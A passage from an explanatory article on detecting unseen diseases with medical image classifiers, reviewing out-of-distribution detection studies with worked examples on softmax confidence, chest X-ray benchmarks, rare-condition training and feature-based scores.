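K is the number of classes, and exp(z) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power z. Every term is positive, and dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to 1.

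Suppose a chest X-ray model has three classes (pneumonia, fluid around the lung and healthy) and its outputs for an image are 6, 1 and 0. The exponentials of these outputs are 403.4, 2.7 and 1.0, so the probability of pneumonia is 403.4 / 407.1, or 99%. An X-ray with pneumonia, an X-ray with a collapsed lung and a photograph of a cat would all get a 99% probability of pneumonia if the model gave these outputs for them.

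Outputs of −4, −9 and −10 also give 99%, because the formula depends only on the differences between outputs. An output of −4 suggests much weaker evidence for pneumonia than an output of 6, but dividing by the total removes this difference.

Using a model's highest output directly, without converting it to a probability, doesn't help much on medical images. On the near inputs of Gutbrod and colleagues, it did about as well as the highest probability on tissue and worse on surgery and brain MRI.

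The brain MRI classifier chooses between two classes, healthy ageing and Alzheimer's disease, so its probabilities depend only on the difference between its two outputs. One detector in the benchmark takes the highest probability, another rescales the outputs first, and a third measures how evenly the probability is spread over the classes. All three had the same AUROCs on brain MRI, as expected if they ranked the images in the same order.

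The formula doesn't measure how foreign an image is, so it can't by itself explain why confidence scores catch more far inputs than near ones on tissue and brain MRI. The rest of the explanation is probably the lack of familiar features that Dietterich and Guyer describe, which leaves a foreign image's class outputs closer to zero and to one another. Halving outputs of 6, 1 and 0, for example, lowers the first class's probability from 99% to 88%. A chest X-ray with a small lesion from an unseen disease still has nearly all the familiar features, so its confidence score hardly changes.

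### Unsure about known images, sure about unknown ones

Low confidence can also mean that an ordinary image is ambiguous. If a chest X-ray could show either pneumonia or fluid, the outputs might be 3, 3 and 0, which gives each disease a probability of 49%. A detector based on low confidence would flag this familiar case and accept the collapsed lung with outputs of 6, 1 and 0.

Li and colleagues found both errors in everyday photographs. Many ImageNet pictures show objects from more than one class, so several labels may be correct. On average, networks were significantly less certain about these pictures than about other in-distribution ones. Confidence separated these multi-class pictures from pictures of new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

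They also found foreign images that produced ordinary levels of confidence. On pictures of striped textures, every confidence score they tried did about as well as chance. Across 14 networks and several collections of foreign images, the average miss rate was over 60% when the threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar images, compared with the 95% expected by chance.

Some methods instead try to measure uncertainty about the network's parameters, commonly by training several networks and combining their predictions. Li and colleagues object that this uncertainty shrinks as the training set grows and would vanish with unlimited training data, even though foreign images would still exist. In their small demonstration with aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, detection got worse as they added training data.

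### An unfamiliar instrument with a familiar name

Gutbrod and colleagues' surgical classifier gave an average probability of 79% when it labeled an instrument in familiar surgery a "grasper", and 94% when it used the same label in robotic surgery on pigs. A detector that accepted images based on high confidence would therefore be more likely to accept the robotic instruments than the real graspers.

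The features of the robotic images lay mostly near those of the grasper class. Gutbrod and colleagues suspect that the classifier tends to use this label for any instrument that doesn't clearly belong to another class. Robotic surgery also uses gripping tools, so some of the grasper labels may have been roughly right, but that wouldn't explain why the classifier was more confident on these images than on the instruments it was trained on.

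Detectors that use only class outputs had an average AUROC of 0.34 on the robotic images. Reversing their scores would raise it to 0.66. But a developer would need robotic images to know to reverse them, and the reversed scores would fail on the foreign tissue, where high confidence does indicate a familiar image.

### Unknown birds above 90% confidence

*Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (Chen, Xiao and Fang, 2026) studies images that lie outside the known classes but are close enough to one of them to get a confident label. Its figures come from photographs of birds and aircraft, not medical images.

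In the bird test, the classifier had learned 100 species and received pictures of 100 others. A detector using the highest class probability accepted 16% of all the unknown birds, but 44% of those the classifier labeled with at least 90% confidence.

These two percentages describe the same accepted pictures. The detector rejected some birds that the classifier was more than 90% confident about, so its threshold must have been above 90%, and every bird it accepted was in the high-confidence group. Dividing 0.163 by 0.442 shows that the classifier was at least 90% confident about roughly 37% of the birds whose species it had never learned. The strict threshold also rejected 24% of the known birds.

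A more capable network did not remove the problem. With a stronger network, the system correctly named and accepted 50% of known aircraft, up from 10%. But it also accepted 87% of high-confidence unknown aircraft, up from 48%. Part of that rise may be because the weaker system accepted few aircraft of any kind.

Chen and colleagues built a detector that checks whether there is enough evidence for the predicted class. Its checks include how close the image's features are to those of training images in that class, and whether another class is almost as close. The detector takes the weakest result as the evidence for the class, then combines it with a measure of how far the features depart from the usual pattern of the training data.

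With both thresholds set to reject 41% of the known birds, the new detector accepted 20% of the high-confidence unknown birds, compared with 26% for the confidence score. Over all unknown birds, the confidence score was slightly better, accepting 10% compared with the new detector's 12%. The new detector's advantage on high-confidence unknowns was larger for aircraft, where it accepted 7% and the confidence score accepted 33%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish unknown images from a known class when their features fully overlap.

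### Confidence on chest X-rays

In *Confidence-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Berger, Paschali and colleagues (2021) ran a medical test with less risk of confounding than most, because they took the known and unseen diseases from the same public collection of chest X-rays, CheXpert, and used only images in which the two did not occur together. One classifier learned to tell an enlarged heart from a collapsed lung, with fracture as the unseen disease. The other learned to tell lung opacity from fluid, with fracture and pneumonia as the unseen diseases.

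| Score | AUROC, fracture unseen | AUROC, fracture and pneumonia unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| Highest probability, several networks averaged | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| ODIN | 0.84 | 0.86 |

An AUROC of 0.46 means the classifier tended to be slightly more confident about the unseen diseases than about the known ones. Pneumonia often appears on an X-ray as an opacity, so a confident prediction of "lung opacity" may have been a reasonable description of some of these images. The other classifier had no such overlap between known and unseen diseases, and its confidence distinguished them better than chance, though not well.

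Neural networks are often overconfident, but correcting this did not help the two classifiers detect unseen diseases. A classifier is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of its answers are right when it gives a probability of 80%. Berger and colleagues found that the classifier with fracture as the unseen disease was reasonably well calibrated, yet its AUROC was only 0.68. Calibration measures how well the probabilities match the classifier's accuracy on known diseases, so they can be accurate without indicating whether a disease is known. Rescaling the outputs, the usual correction for overconfidence, left the AUROC at 0.68 for this classifier and 0.44 for the second.

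ODIN's results are the main evidence against dismissing class outputs. ODIN changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the highest probability, assuming that this raises confidence more for familiar images than for foreign ones. It therefore measures how the classifier's output responds to a change, which can carry information that the original probability lacks. Berger and colleagues traced nearly all of the improvement to the pixel changes. But ODIN performed poorly on the near inputs of Gutbrod and colleagues, with AUROCs between 0.42 and 0.61.

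### "No disease" as the default answer

A softmax classifier gives an unseen disease the name of something else. Chest X-ray models that score each disease separately convert each output z to a probability on its own:

probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

These probabilities can all be low at once, whether the patient has an unseen disease or is healthy. The table shows the four output probabilities of an invented model.

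| Patient | Pneumonia | Fluid | Enlarged heart | Nodule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | −4 (2%) | −3.5 (3%) | −3 (5%) | −4 (2%) |
| Pneumonia | 3 (95%) | −1 (27%) | −3 (5%) | −4 (2%) |
| Collapsed lung | −4 (2%) | −3.5 (3%) | −3 (5%) | −4 (2%) |
| Pneumonia and collapsed lung | 3 (95%) | −1 (27%) | −3 (5%) | −4 (2%) |

All four answers are correct for the patient with only a collapsed lung, who has no pneumonia, fluid, enlarged heart or nodule. The mistake is to read four correct noes as "healthy". If the four diseases occur independently, the chance that the patient has none of them is 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.95 × 0.98, or about 89%, which is also a reasonable estimate for those four diseases.

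A confidence score can't fix the model's failure to detect unseen diseases. Flagging images whose highest disease probability is low would flag every healthy patient. Flagging images with probabilities near 50% would miss the collapsed lung, because its probabilities are as far from 50% as those for a healthy chest. If the patient also has pneumonia, the model at least reports the pneumonia, but it still misses the collapsed lung.

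Commercial software has the same structure. *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis* tested a product, Lunit INSIGHT CXR, that gives a score from 0 to 100 for each of ten findings. Fracture is not one of them, so a patient whose only problem is a broken rib could get ten low scores that are all correct.

Some systems add a general output for "abnormal". In *External Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Triaging System for Chest X-Rays*, a system with such an output missed lung opacity on 38 X-rays but still marked 25 of them as abnormal. Opacity was one of its known findings, though, so a general output might do less well on a disease missing from training.

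### CheXseen

Shi, Malhi and colleagues (2021) directly tested whether models mistake chests with unseen diseases for healthy ones in *CheXseen*. They also used CheXpert, which has 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients. After removing overlapping labels and the label for medical devices, they kept "no disease" and nine diseases. They say they split the diseases into seen and unseen by how common each was. The three seen diseases were consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), fluid around the lung and an enlarged heart. The six unseen diseases were fluid within the lung, lung lesions, partial lung collapse, fractures, air around the lung (called collapsed lung in earlier examples) and other disorders of the lung's lining.

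They trained four models:

- The all-labels model received every image and every label.
- The any-disease model received every image but only learned to tell disease from no disease.
- The unlabelled model received every image, without the labels for the six unseen diseases.
- The restricted model received no image that showed any of the six.

The test used 500 X-ray examinations labelled by a majority vote of radiologists. The AUROCs below measure how well each model separated patients with a disease from patients without any. In a detector test, AUROC would instead measure how well the model separated unseen diseases from known ones.

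| Model | Only unseen diseases | Only seen diseases | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-labels | 0.957 | 0.962 | 0.999 |
| Any-disease | 0.961 | 0.967 | 0.999 |
| Unlabelled | 0.957 | 0.974 | 0.999 |
| Restricted | 0.937 | 0.968 | 0.997 |

The restricted model did worst on patients who had only unseen diseases. Shi and colleagues conclude that models tend to misclassify these patients as "no disease". When patients had a seen disease as well as an unseen one, the restricted model still recognised almost all of them as sick.

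The direction of the result fits the four-output example, but the effect is small. An AUROC of 0.937 means the restricted model ranked a patient with only unseen diseases as sicker than a healthy patient about 94% of the time. The all-labels model did so about 96% of the time. Shi and colleagues report a difference of 0.035, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.016 to 0.059, although the AUROCs differ by only 0.020. They don't report the number of false "no disease" answers, which would depend on the threshold.

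Much of the improvement from having both kinds of disease does not depend on whether the model was trained on them. The all-labels model was trained on all nine diseases, and its score also rose by 0.042, from 0.957 to 0.999, probably because X-rays of patients with several diseases look more abnormal. The restricted model's score rose by 0.060, so at most about a third of that rise can come from the diseases being unseen.

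The unlabelled model did as well as the all-labels model on patients with only unseen diseases. Its training data had no label for a collapsed lung but included X-rays of collapsed lungs that lacked the label "no disease". The model could therefore learn that these patients were unhealthy without learning which disease they had. Leaving a disease off the list of labels may therefore do less damage than leaving its images out of the training set.

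Unseen diseases didn't make the seen ones noticeably harder to detect. On the three seen diseases, the average AUROC was 0.861 for the restricted model, 0.851 for the all-labels model and 0.888 for the unlabelled model. Shi and colleagues suggest that learning many diseases at once may have interfered with the all-labels model's training.

### A few labelled examples

Shi and colleagues then tested whether the models contained usable evidence of the unseen diseases. Using 200 labelled examinations that the four models had not been trained on, they trained small classifiers to tell whether an X-ray showed any of the six diseases. The classifiers received a model's features just before the decision layer, its final outputs, or a heat map of the areas that had influenced its answer.

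Features worked best, with an average AUROC of 0.873, compared with 0.860 for the final outputs and 0.851 for the heat maps. Shi and colleagues suggest that the last step discards information about unseen diseases because that information doesn't help with the training task. The difference of 0.013 between features and final outputs was statistically significant, but it is weak support for a large loss at that step.

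Which model the features came from mattered even less. With the best kind of small classifier, features from the restricted model gave an AUROC of 0.870, and features from the all-labels model gave 0.875. Training on labelled examples of the six diseases added almost nothing, so on this test the restricted model can't have lost many of the useful features.

That conclusion needs some caution, because the any-disease model, which was trained only to separate sick patients from healthy ones, had the best result, 0.879. Many patients with an unseen disease also have a seen one, so a small classifier could do well by recognising generally abnormal chests. Shi and colleagues mention such correlations between diseases as a limitation. The small classifiers were also trained on labelled examples of the same six diseases they were tested on, which isn't possible for a disease that nobody has anticipated.

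### More recent tests

When Gutbrod and colleagues (2025) gave their brain MRI classifier scans of strokes, its outputs for "cognitively normal" were nearly identical to those for familiar scans. The classifier had only two classes, cognitively normal and Alzheimer's disease, so it had to assign every stroke patient to one of them.

Two competitions and benchmarks from 2026 test a slightly different ability, which is recognising an unseen disease once someone has named it. The chest X-ray competition withheld the labels for its six findings, but the later paper on it, *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026), explains that entrants used the same training images as in another task. Their models therefore resemble the unlabelled model in CheXseen, which readily identified such patients as sick.

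*Diagnosis by Composition* (2026) uses a stricter design for CT. It removes from training every scan that shows a chosen disease, then gives the trained model the disease's name and tests whether it can find those scans. But a hospital that has never thought of a disease can't supply its name. A model could also fail this test while treating the scans as abnormal, or pass it and output "no disease" when nobody asks about the disease that is present.

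Models that answer in words can also be limited to a fixed list. *MC-CXR* (2026) instructs a model to choose exactly one of 12 options for a chest X-ray, made up of 11 findings and "No Finding". A curved spine is not among the findings, so for a patient with no other abnormality, "No Finding" is the natural but false choice.

A model without a list can still force an unfamiliar object into a familiar category. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes how one such model responded to a computer-made chest X-ray that contained an apple. The model identified the apple as a breast implant and remained highly confident when its developers challenged it. This is a single example with an artificial image, but it resembles a near input because everything around the apple looked like an ordinary chest.

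The confidence a model states in words may not even separate its right answers from its wrong ones. *Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction* (2026) tested MedGemma, a medical model that processes both images and text, on small images of bowel tissue. With one version of the instructions, it labelled 84% of the images of mucus and 90% of those of normal bowel lining as smooth muscle. Both tissues were on its list of possible answers, and it stated a confidence of 0.95 for these mistakes.

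## What narrows the gap

A classifier with a fixed list of diseases can't answer "none of these". One remedy is to add that answer and train the classifier to give it for images of diseases outside the list. Developers often have such images already. A medical archive may hold a few cases each of many rare diseases, too few for a classifier to learn to name any of them reliably.

### Learning from known rare diseases

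*Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Guha Roy, Ren and colleagues, 2021) tested this remedy on photographs of skin. The 14,427 cases came from 17 sites in California and Hawaii, where medical assistants took up to six photographs per case with ordinary digital cameras. Dermatologists supplied the diagnoses. The classifier's list of diagnoses consisted of the 26 conditions with at least 100 cases each. The other 199 conditions made up 22% of the cases, and some had only one case.

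The 199 rare conditions were split into 68 for training, 66 for choosing settings and 65 for the final test. No condition was in more than one group, so every rare condition in the test was an unseen disease. Common and rare cases also came from the same collection, so a detector was less likely to succeed by recognising a different camera or clinic.

The network gives a probability to each of 94 conditions, 26 common and 68 rare. Training adjusts the network to make this loss as small as possible:

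loss = −log p(y | x) − λ log p(g | x)

Here x is the case, y is its correct condition, and g is the group y belongs to, common or rare. The network gives the correct condition a probability of p(y | x), and p(g | x) is the total probability of all conditions in that group. The number λ sets how much weight the group gets. After training, the detector's score is the total probability of the 68 rare conditions.

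Suppose a training case shows rare condition A, and the network gives 10% probability to A, 30% to the other rare conditions and 60% to the common ones. With λ = 0.1, the loss is 2.303 + 0.1 × 0.916 = 2.39. If 20 percentage points move from the common conditions to the other rare ones, the term for condition A stays the same, but the term for the group shrinks and the loss falls to 2.35. Training therefore pushes the network to give probability to rare conditions in general. A case with an unseen disease may not match any of the 68 well, but small probabilities for many of them can add up to a high score.

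| Method | AUROC | FPR95 | Accuracy on common conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 0.721 | 81.3% | 69.1% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.681 | 90.4% | 69.1% |
| Outlier exposure | 0.729 | 81.0% | 68.2% |
| One "other" class | 0.756 | 72.3% | 72.8% |
| 68 rare classes, no group term | 0.783 | 72.9% | 75.6% |
| 68 rare classes with group term, λ = 0.1 | 0.794 | 65.9% | 74.0% |

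All six methods start from the same network, pretrained on a very large collection of everyday photographs. Highest class probability and Mahalanobis distance use no rare cases in training. Outlier exposure trains the network to spread its probability evenly over the common conditions when a case is rare, but this barely helped. Grouping the rare conditions into a single "other" class worked better, and giving them separate classes worked better still. Guha Roy and colleagues suggest this is because 68 dissimilar conditions are hard to fit into one class.

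The group term has to stay small. With λ = 1, AUROC fell to 0.713, lower than with no rare cases, and accuracy on common conditions fell to 50.5%. The paper compares this setting to training a network only to separate common from rare conditions.

Even the best result in the table, an FPR95 of 65.9%, means that the detector would either miss about two thirds of the unseen diseases or flag about two thirds of the common cases, depending on the convention. Guha Roy and colleagues point out that the test may be somewhat too strict, because some of the rare conditions seen in a real clinic would have been in the training set.

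They also varied the number of rare conditions used in training:

| Rare conditions | Rare cases | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.721 |
| 17 | 230 | 0.731 |
| 34 | 483 | 0.774 |
| 51 | 768 | 0.787 |
| 68 | 1,111 | 0.794 |

They see no sign of a plateau and expect that more rare conditions could help further. But the last two steps raised the AUROC by only 0.013 and 0.007, and it varied between training runs with a standard deviation of about 0.010. The number of conditions and the number of cases also rose together, so the table can't show which mattered.

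### A few retinal scans per disease

Skin clinics photograph many rare conditions, but other specialties may have far fewer examples. *Few-shot out-of-distribution detection for automated screening in retinal OCT images* (Araújo, Aresta and colleagues, 2023) tested how few examples are enough. Its classifier labeled optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which show cross-sections of the retina, as healthy or as one of three forms of age-related macular degeneration.

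The near inputs were scans of three other retinal diseases. Diabetic macular oedema and retinal vein occlusion cause fluid to collect in the retina, while Stargardt disease is an inherited disorder that usually doesn't. The far inputs were photographs of the back of the eye.

One of their scores, cosine distance, measures the angle between an image's features f and the average features m of the best-matching class:

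cosine distance = 1 − (f · m) / (|f| |m|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists, and the bottom is the product of their vector lengths. Two lists in the same proportions have a distance of zero, even if one has much larger numbers.

The table shows AUROCs before and after Araújo and colleagues added an "other" class and trained it on four scans of each of the three diseases.

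| Score | Near, before | Near, after | Far, before | Far, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How evenly probability is spread | 0.706 | 0.811 | 0.614 | 0.623 |
| Cosine distance | 0.851 | 0.911 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Probability of "other" | – | 0.935 | – | 0.671 |

Changing the score improved detection before any retraining. Cosine distance had a near AUROC of 0.851 with the original classifier, so the features already contained information that the class outputs lost. Mahalanobis distance used the same features but reached only 0.656. Araújo and colleagues suspect that the features don't follow the bell-shaped distribution this score assumes.

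The examples behind the 0.935 came from the same three diseases as the test scans, so it isn't a result for unseen diseases. It shows that a developer needs only a few example scans of a disease once someone has thought to look for it. One scan per disease gave 0.852, and eight gave 0.964.

A better test of detecting unseen diseases is to train on one disease and look for another. Training with examples of Stargardt disease changed the detection of diabetic macular oedema by only 0.5% to 3.3%, and training with examples of oedema changed the detection of Stargardt disease by between −2.5% and 1.0%. Araújo and colleagues explain that the classifier treated fluid as a sign of "wet" macular degeneration, because that was the only one of its original classes that showed fluid. Of the two diseases, only oedema provides scans that can correct this.

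The "other" class also did poorly on the photographs, with an AUROC of 0.671. It was trained on three diseases in OCT scans, and a photograph of the retina resembles none of them. With this score, near inputs are easier to detect than far ones, which reverses the usual gap. A developer who wants to catch both would do better with cosine distance.

### When new diseases don't resemble the examples

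Li and colleagues found the same limit with everyday photographs. They trained a network to tell keyboards from porcupines and added an "unseen" class, trained on pictures of cups and skyscrapers. The network put bottles and cans in the "unseen" class, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups. They conclude that such a class works only if its training examples are very similar to the unseen images that appear later.

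The skin results suggest that this conclusion is a little too strong, since examples of 68 rare conditions improved the detection of 65 others. A new skin condition is more likely to resemble one of 68 conditions than one of two, and examples of 17 conditions hardly helped. But many skin conditions share redness, scaling or altered colour, so a developer of a chest X-ray model can't assume that examples of rare lung infections will help the model detect a broken rib.

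Outlier exposure can also make a model less accurate on altered images of the classes it already knows. Li and colleagues trained one network normally on ten classes of photograph and another with outlier exposure. The exposed network was better at detecting most kinds of new object, but not handwritten digits, and its accuracy on altered pictures of the ten known classes was more than 10% lower. In a hospital, a model trained this way could detect more unseen diseases but be less accurate on scans from a new machine. The skin study didn't test for this, because its accuracy figures come from the same collection as its training images.

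Every version of this remedy also depends on someone having the examples, as did CheXseen's small classifiers, which were fitted to 200 labelled X-ray examinations.

### Features from broader training

If a network never learned the features that would show a disease, one remedy is to start from a network trained more broadly. The classifier may keep general features from the earlier training even though they aren't needed to predict its labels.

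Guha Roy and colleagues compared four starting points, each followed by the same training with the two-part loss:

| Starting network | AUROC | Accuracy on common conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on ImageNet | 0.770 | 69.7% |
| Trained on a much larger photograph collection | 0.794 | 74.0% |
| Also trained on unlabelled skin photographs, matched by image | 0.772 | 69.0% |
| Also trained on unlabelled skin photographs, matched by case | 0.788 | 70.7% |

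The training on unlabelled photographs uses contrastive learning. Matching by image trains the network to produce similar features for two altered copies of one photograph, and different features for other photographs. Matching by case does the same with different photographs of the same patient's condition, and neither method requires a diagnosis.

The larger collection of everyday photographs gave the best result, although the unlabelled skin images were closer to the task. The differences are small, and the two kinds of training seem to complement each other. A search through 40 networks chose the five that worked best together on the 66 conditions set aside for choosing settings. Three had started from the larger collection and two from case matching. Averaging their scores gave an AUROC of 0.830, an FPR95 of 61.4% and an accuracy of 76.3%. Five networks from the larger collection alone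 gave an AUROC of 0.816 and an FPR95 of 62.6%.

Unlabelled images also make it less clear which diseases are "unseen". The extra skin photographs came mainly from skin cancer clinics in Australia and New Zealand and had no diagnoses, so some may have shown conditions from the test. The network would then have processed images of those conditions without labels for them, much like CheXseen's unlabelled model.

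Li and colleagues accept that broad pretraining usually helps, but they doubt that scale alone will close the gap. The largest network they tested was trained on internet-scale data. Using that network's features, their oracle, the simple classifier fitted to labelled familiar and foreign images, still had an error of over 5% on new classes of object. Existing scores did clearly worse than the oracle because they were computed without information about which features mattered. Combining a distance score with a confidence score didn't reliably help either, since both can fail on the same image.

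These results come from natural images, and medical foundation models may do better on medical images. The strongest evidence for this is the pathology detector ZIO, which reached an AUROC of 0.93 on unfamiliar brain tumours, though this fell to 0.75 with features from small tiles.

### Scores from several layers

A network's early layers may keep evidence that is lost by the last layer. The all-layer Mahalanobis score includes these early layers, but foreign examples are needed to set each layer's weight. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection*, found that the weights vary greatly with the examples used. Early layers got the most weight for tissue images, while later layers got more for everyday photographs.

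Their detector, PRISM, uses only ordinary images. It averages each layer's outputs over the whole picture, scales the results to the same length and joins them into one list. It then finds the 512 directions in which the lists of training images vary most. The score is a product:

score = (squared Mahalanobis distance within those directions) × (squared length of what they leave out)

The distance grows when an image combines familiar features in unusual ways, and the leftover length grows when the image varies in ways the training images hardly do. An image needs some of both kinds of difference to score high.

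On the three tasks of Gutbrod and colleagues, PRISM averaged an AUROC of 0.92 on tissue, 0.93 on surgical images and almost 1 on brain MRI. Each average gives equal weight to near inputs, far inputs and added "extreme" inputs such as natural photographs. Even if PRISM scored 1 on the far and extreme tissue inputs, its AUROC on the near ones must have been at least 3 × 0.92 − 2 = 0.76. The minimum for surgery is 0.78. Last-layer Mahalanobis distance scored 0.63 on the near tissue inputs and 0.76 on the near surgical ones, so PRISM did better on both, though perhaps only slightly on surgery.

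Some of that improvement may come from differences between scanners, to which early layers respond strongly. Consistent with this, PRISM had an AUROC of 0.69 on the hardest near test for ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, while a score based on the last layer reached 0.75. Krumpl and colleagues take this as a sign that the best depth varies with the kind of foreign image. A fairer medical test would use unfamiliar tumours imaged only on the original scanner.

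### Following an image into noise

Diffusion models can score an image without a classifier. Developers train them by adding random noise to images and having a network predict the noise. One can work out from a good prediction how to change a noisy image to make it more like the training images.

Abdi, Caetano and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories*, use these predictions without rebuilding the image. They move a new image towards pure noise in five steps and record the network's prediction at each step. The score combines the predictions with how fast they change:

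score = ‖sum of the five predictions‖ + ‖sum of their rates of change‖

The bars stand for the overall size of a list of numbers, one for each pixel value. Images unlike the ordinary ones should take a differently curved path into noise, which changes one or both parts of the score. The detector flags an image if its score would be unusual among those of ordinary images, so it can flag scores that are too low as well as too high, which a simple threshold on likelihood can't do.

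Abdi and colleagues tested the method on six collections of small images. The AUROCs below are for a version that was pretrained on one medical collection (colon tissue for colour images, kidney cells for greyscale ones) and not retrained for each task.

| Ordinary images from | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 0.896 | 0.956 |
| Skin lesions | 0.773 | 0.991 |
| Colon tissue | 0.921 | 0.966 |
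| Kidney cells | 0.646 | 0.999 |
| Chest X-rays, pneumonia collection | 0.868 | 1.000 |
| Chest X-rays, COVID-19 collection | 0.893 | 0.707 |
| Average | 0.833 | 0.937 |

The new method's near average was higher than that of any other method tested on all six collections; the next best reached 0.773. For the four collections of cells, tissue and skin, the paper also reports results for an older model that another group had trained with artificial foreign images. The lead is smaller there, with the new method averaging 0.81 on near inputs and the older one 0.80. The gap between near and far is still wide for kidney cells and skin lesions, and it is reversed for the COVID-19 collection.

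The near inputs came from the same collections as the ordinary images, which reduces the risk that a detector merely reacts to a change of hospital. However, in collections with only two classes, the ordinary images showed healthy patients and the near ones showed diseased patients. The two X-ray results therefore show how well the score separates sick patients from healthy ones. A detector for a pneumonia classifier has a different task, which is to accept pneumonia but flag a disease the classifier never learned.

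The choice of training images mattered a great deal. On blood cells, a diffusion model trained on ImageNet had a near AUROC of only 0.60, while one trained on blood cells reached 0.89 and one trained on colon tissue reached 0.90. Training on all the colour medical collections together gave only 0.78. Abdi and colleagues recommend training on a large collection of one consistent kind of image. Everyday photographs were the best starting point for the skin classifier, so the right pretraining seems to depend on the method as well as the images.

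The pictures were also only 128 pixels wide. At that resolution, a 10 mm nodule on a 350 mm wide chest film would be less than four pixels across.

Li and colleagues have a more general objection to models of ordinary images, which is that a better model can be a worse detector. In their simplest example, ordinary data are single numbers that follow a bell curve centred on 0, and foreign data follow the same curve centred on 2. An accurate model of the ordinary data gives its lowest likelihoods to numbers far from 0 in either direction, which works out to an AUROC of about 0.86. A model centred far below 0 would describe the data very badly, but it would give lower likelihoods to larger numbers and reach 0.92, because the foreign numbers happen to lie on the high side, which no one could tell from the ordinary data alone.

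They also found that a modern diffusion model could fail badly when they used its prediction error as the score. Abdi and colleagues use a different score, so that finding doesn't directly apply to their model. But their model still learns only what ordinary images look like, not which differences from them are signs of disease.

### Scoring regions separately

PRISM averages over the whole picture, which dilutes a small lesion. Scoring regions separately and keeping the highest score avoids this.

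In the earlier example, a 10 mm nodule had pixels that scored 10 instead of 1 and raised the average of a whole chest film by 0.5%. Suppose software divides the film into about 376 squares, each 20 mm wide, and averages each one separately. A nodule that lies entirely inside one square fills about 20% of it and raises that square's average from 1 to about 2.8.

The drawback is that an ordinary film now has 376 chances to cause a false alarm. If each square had a 5% chance and the squares were independent, nearly every healthy patient would trigger at least one alarm. For the detector to flag only 5% of healthy patients, each square can cause a false alarm in only about one of every 7,300 films. On a bell curve, this raises the threshold from 1.645 to about 3.64 standard deviations above the average.

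| Shift in the square's score, in standard deviations | Flagged if it were the only square | Flagged as one of 376 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 5% |
| 3 | 91% | 26% |
| 4 | 99% | 64% |
| 5 | over 99% | 91% |

Whether regions help therefore depends on how much ordinary squares vary. A square of lung beside the heart looks different from one at the edge of the ribs. If the detector compares both with the same average, normal anatomy can score higher than a nodule. Comparing each square with the same place in other patients would help only if the software can align their bodies well. Neighbouring squares also tend to vary together, so the penalty is smaller than the table suggests. The penalty is larger in three dimensions, since a chest CT cut into 20 mm cubes has about 4,600 regions.

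Some scoring methods fall between an average and a maximum. Abdi and colleagues calculate the size of their lists from the cubes of the values, which gives large values more influence. In the nodule example, averaging the cubes and taking the cube root would raise the film's score by about 15% instead of 0.5%, but it would also magnify bright edges and noise. Abdi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't show a radiologist where to look, because it returns only one number per image.

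Smaller regions also lose context, which may have happened with ZIO's tiles. An enlarged heart is hard to recognise in a 20 mm square because its edge looks much like a normal heart's. Krumpl and colleagues note that adapting pooling to specific places in an image might improve results on individual tasks, but they expect the added settings to make a detector less transferable. A practical system might combine a whole-image score with a regional one, though each additional score adds false alarms.

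### Models that can name diseases outside the list

Some models learn from images paired with text and can compare an image with any written description. The user supplies the list of possible answers, so a disease can be "unseen" in more than one sense. It may be missing from the user's list even though the model was trained on many captioned images of it. Or it may appear in the training text but in none of the images. Only a disease absent from both is entirely new to the model.

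In ZIO's brain tumour test, the researchers' descriptions did not include the 118 foreign types, but the large underlying model may have learned from slides of some of them. The result of 0.93 is therefore evidence about unlisted diseases, and it may not hold for a disease that the underlying model never processed. A hospital could still benefit, because many diseases missing from a classifier's list are well known to medicine.

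A user could take advantage of this by adding names that are not on the classifier's list. Suppose a model rates an X-ray's similarity to "pneumonia" at 0.21, to "healthy chest" at 0.20 and to "fluid around the lung" at 0.18. Multiplying these by 100, a common scaling, and applying the softmax formula gives pneumonia a probability of 71%. If the user adds "collapsed lung" and its similarity is 0.29, its probability is over 99%, and the software can flag the image because the best match is not on the list.

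This resembles the 68 extra classes in the skin study, except that the user supplies words instead of photographs. It fails if the model never learned to connect the words with the picture, which is most likely for the rarest diseases. A longer list also makes it more likely that a wrong name will match an ordinary image.

*Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models* (Ju, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) instead uses fuller descriptions of the known classes, so nobody has to name the unseen disease. The descriptions name the organ, the type of image, the disease and the appearance of the lesion at increasing levels of detail. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, wrote them once, and clinicians checked them.

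Ju and colleagues compared seven medical image-and-text models, some general-purpose and some built for a particular field of medicine, on images that included photographs of the retina, tissue slides and chest X-rays. The foreign images differed in anatomy or diagnosis, differed in image type or quality, or came from ImageNet. The fuller descriptions improved detection overall, but not for every model or kind of foreign image, and some combinations did worse on ImageNet photographs. Ju and colleagues attribute this to the medical models' specialised training, which leaves them less able to recognise natural images as foreign. They report more consistent gains on images that differ in type or quality, but these are covariate shifts, so the gains are weak evidence of better detection of unseen diseases.

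## Why the missed cases may carry the clinical risk

Missing an unseen disease matters only if it can hurt the patient. Gutbrod and colleagues warn that a confident wrong answer on unfamiliar data can cause a silent and potentially catastrophic failure in healthcare. But they measured how well detectors separate images, not what happens to patients whose images the detectors miss.

The claim that unseen diseases carry more risk than foreign images compares two products, one for each group:

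expected harm = number of images × share the detector accepts × share that staff fail to catch × average harm of a wrong answer

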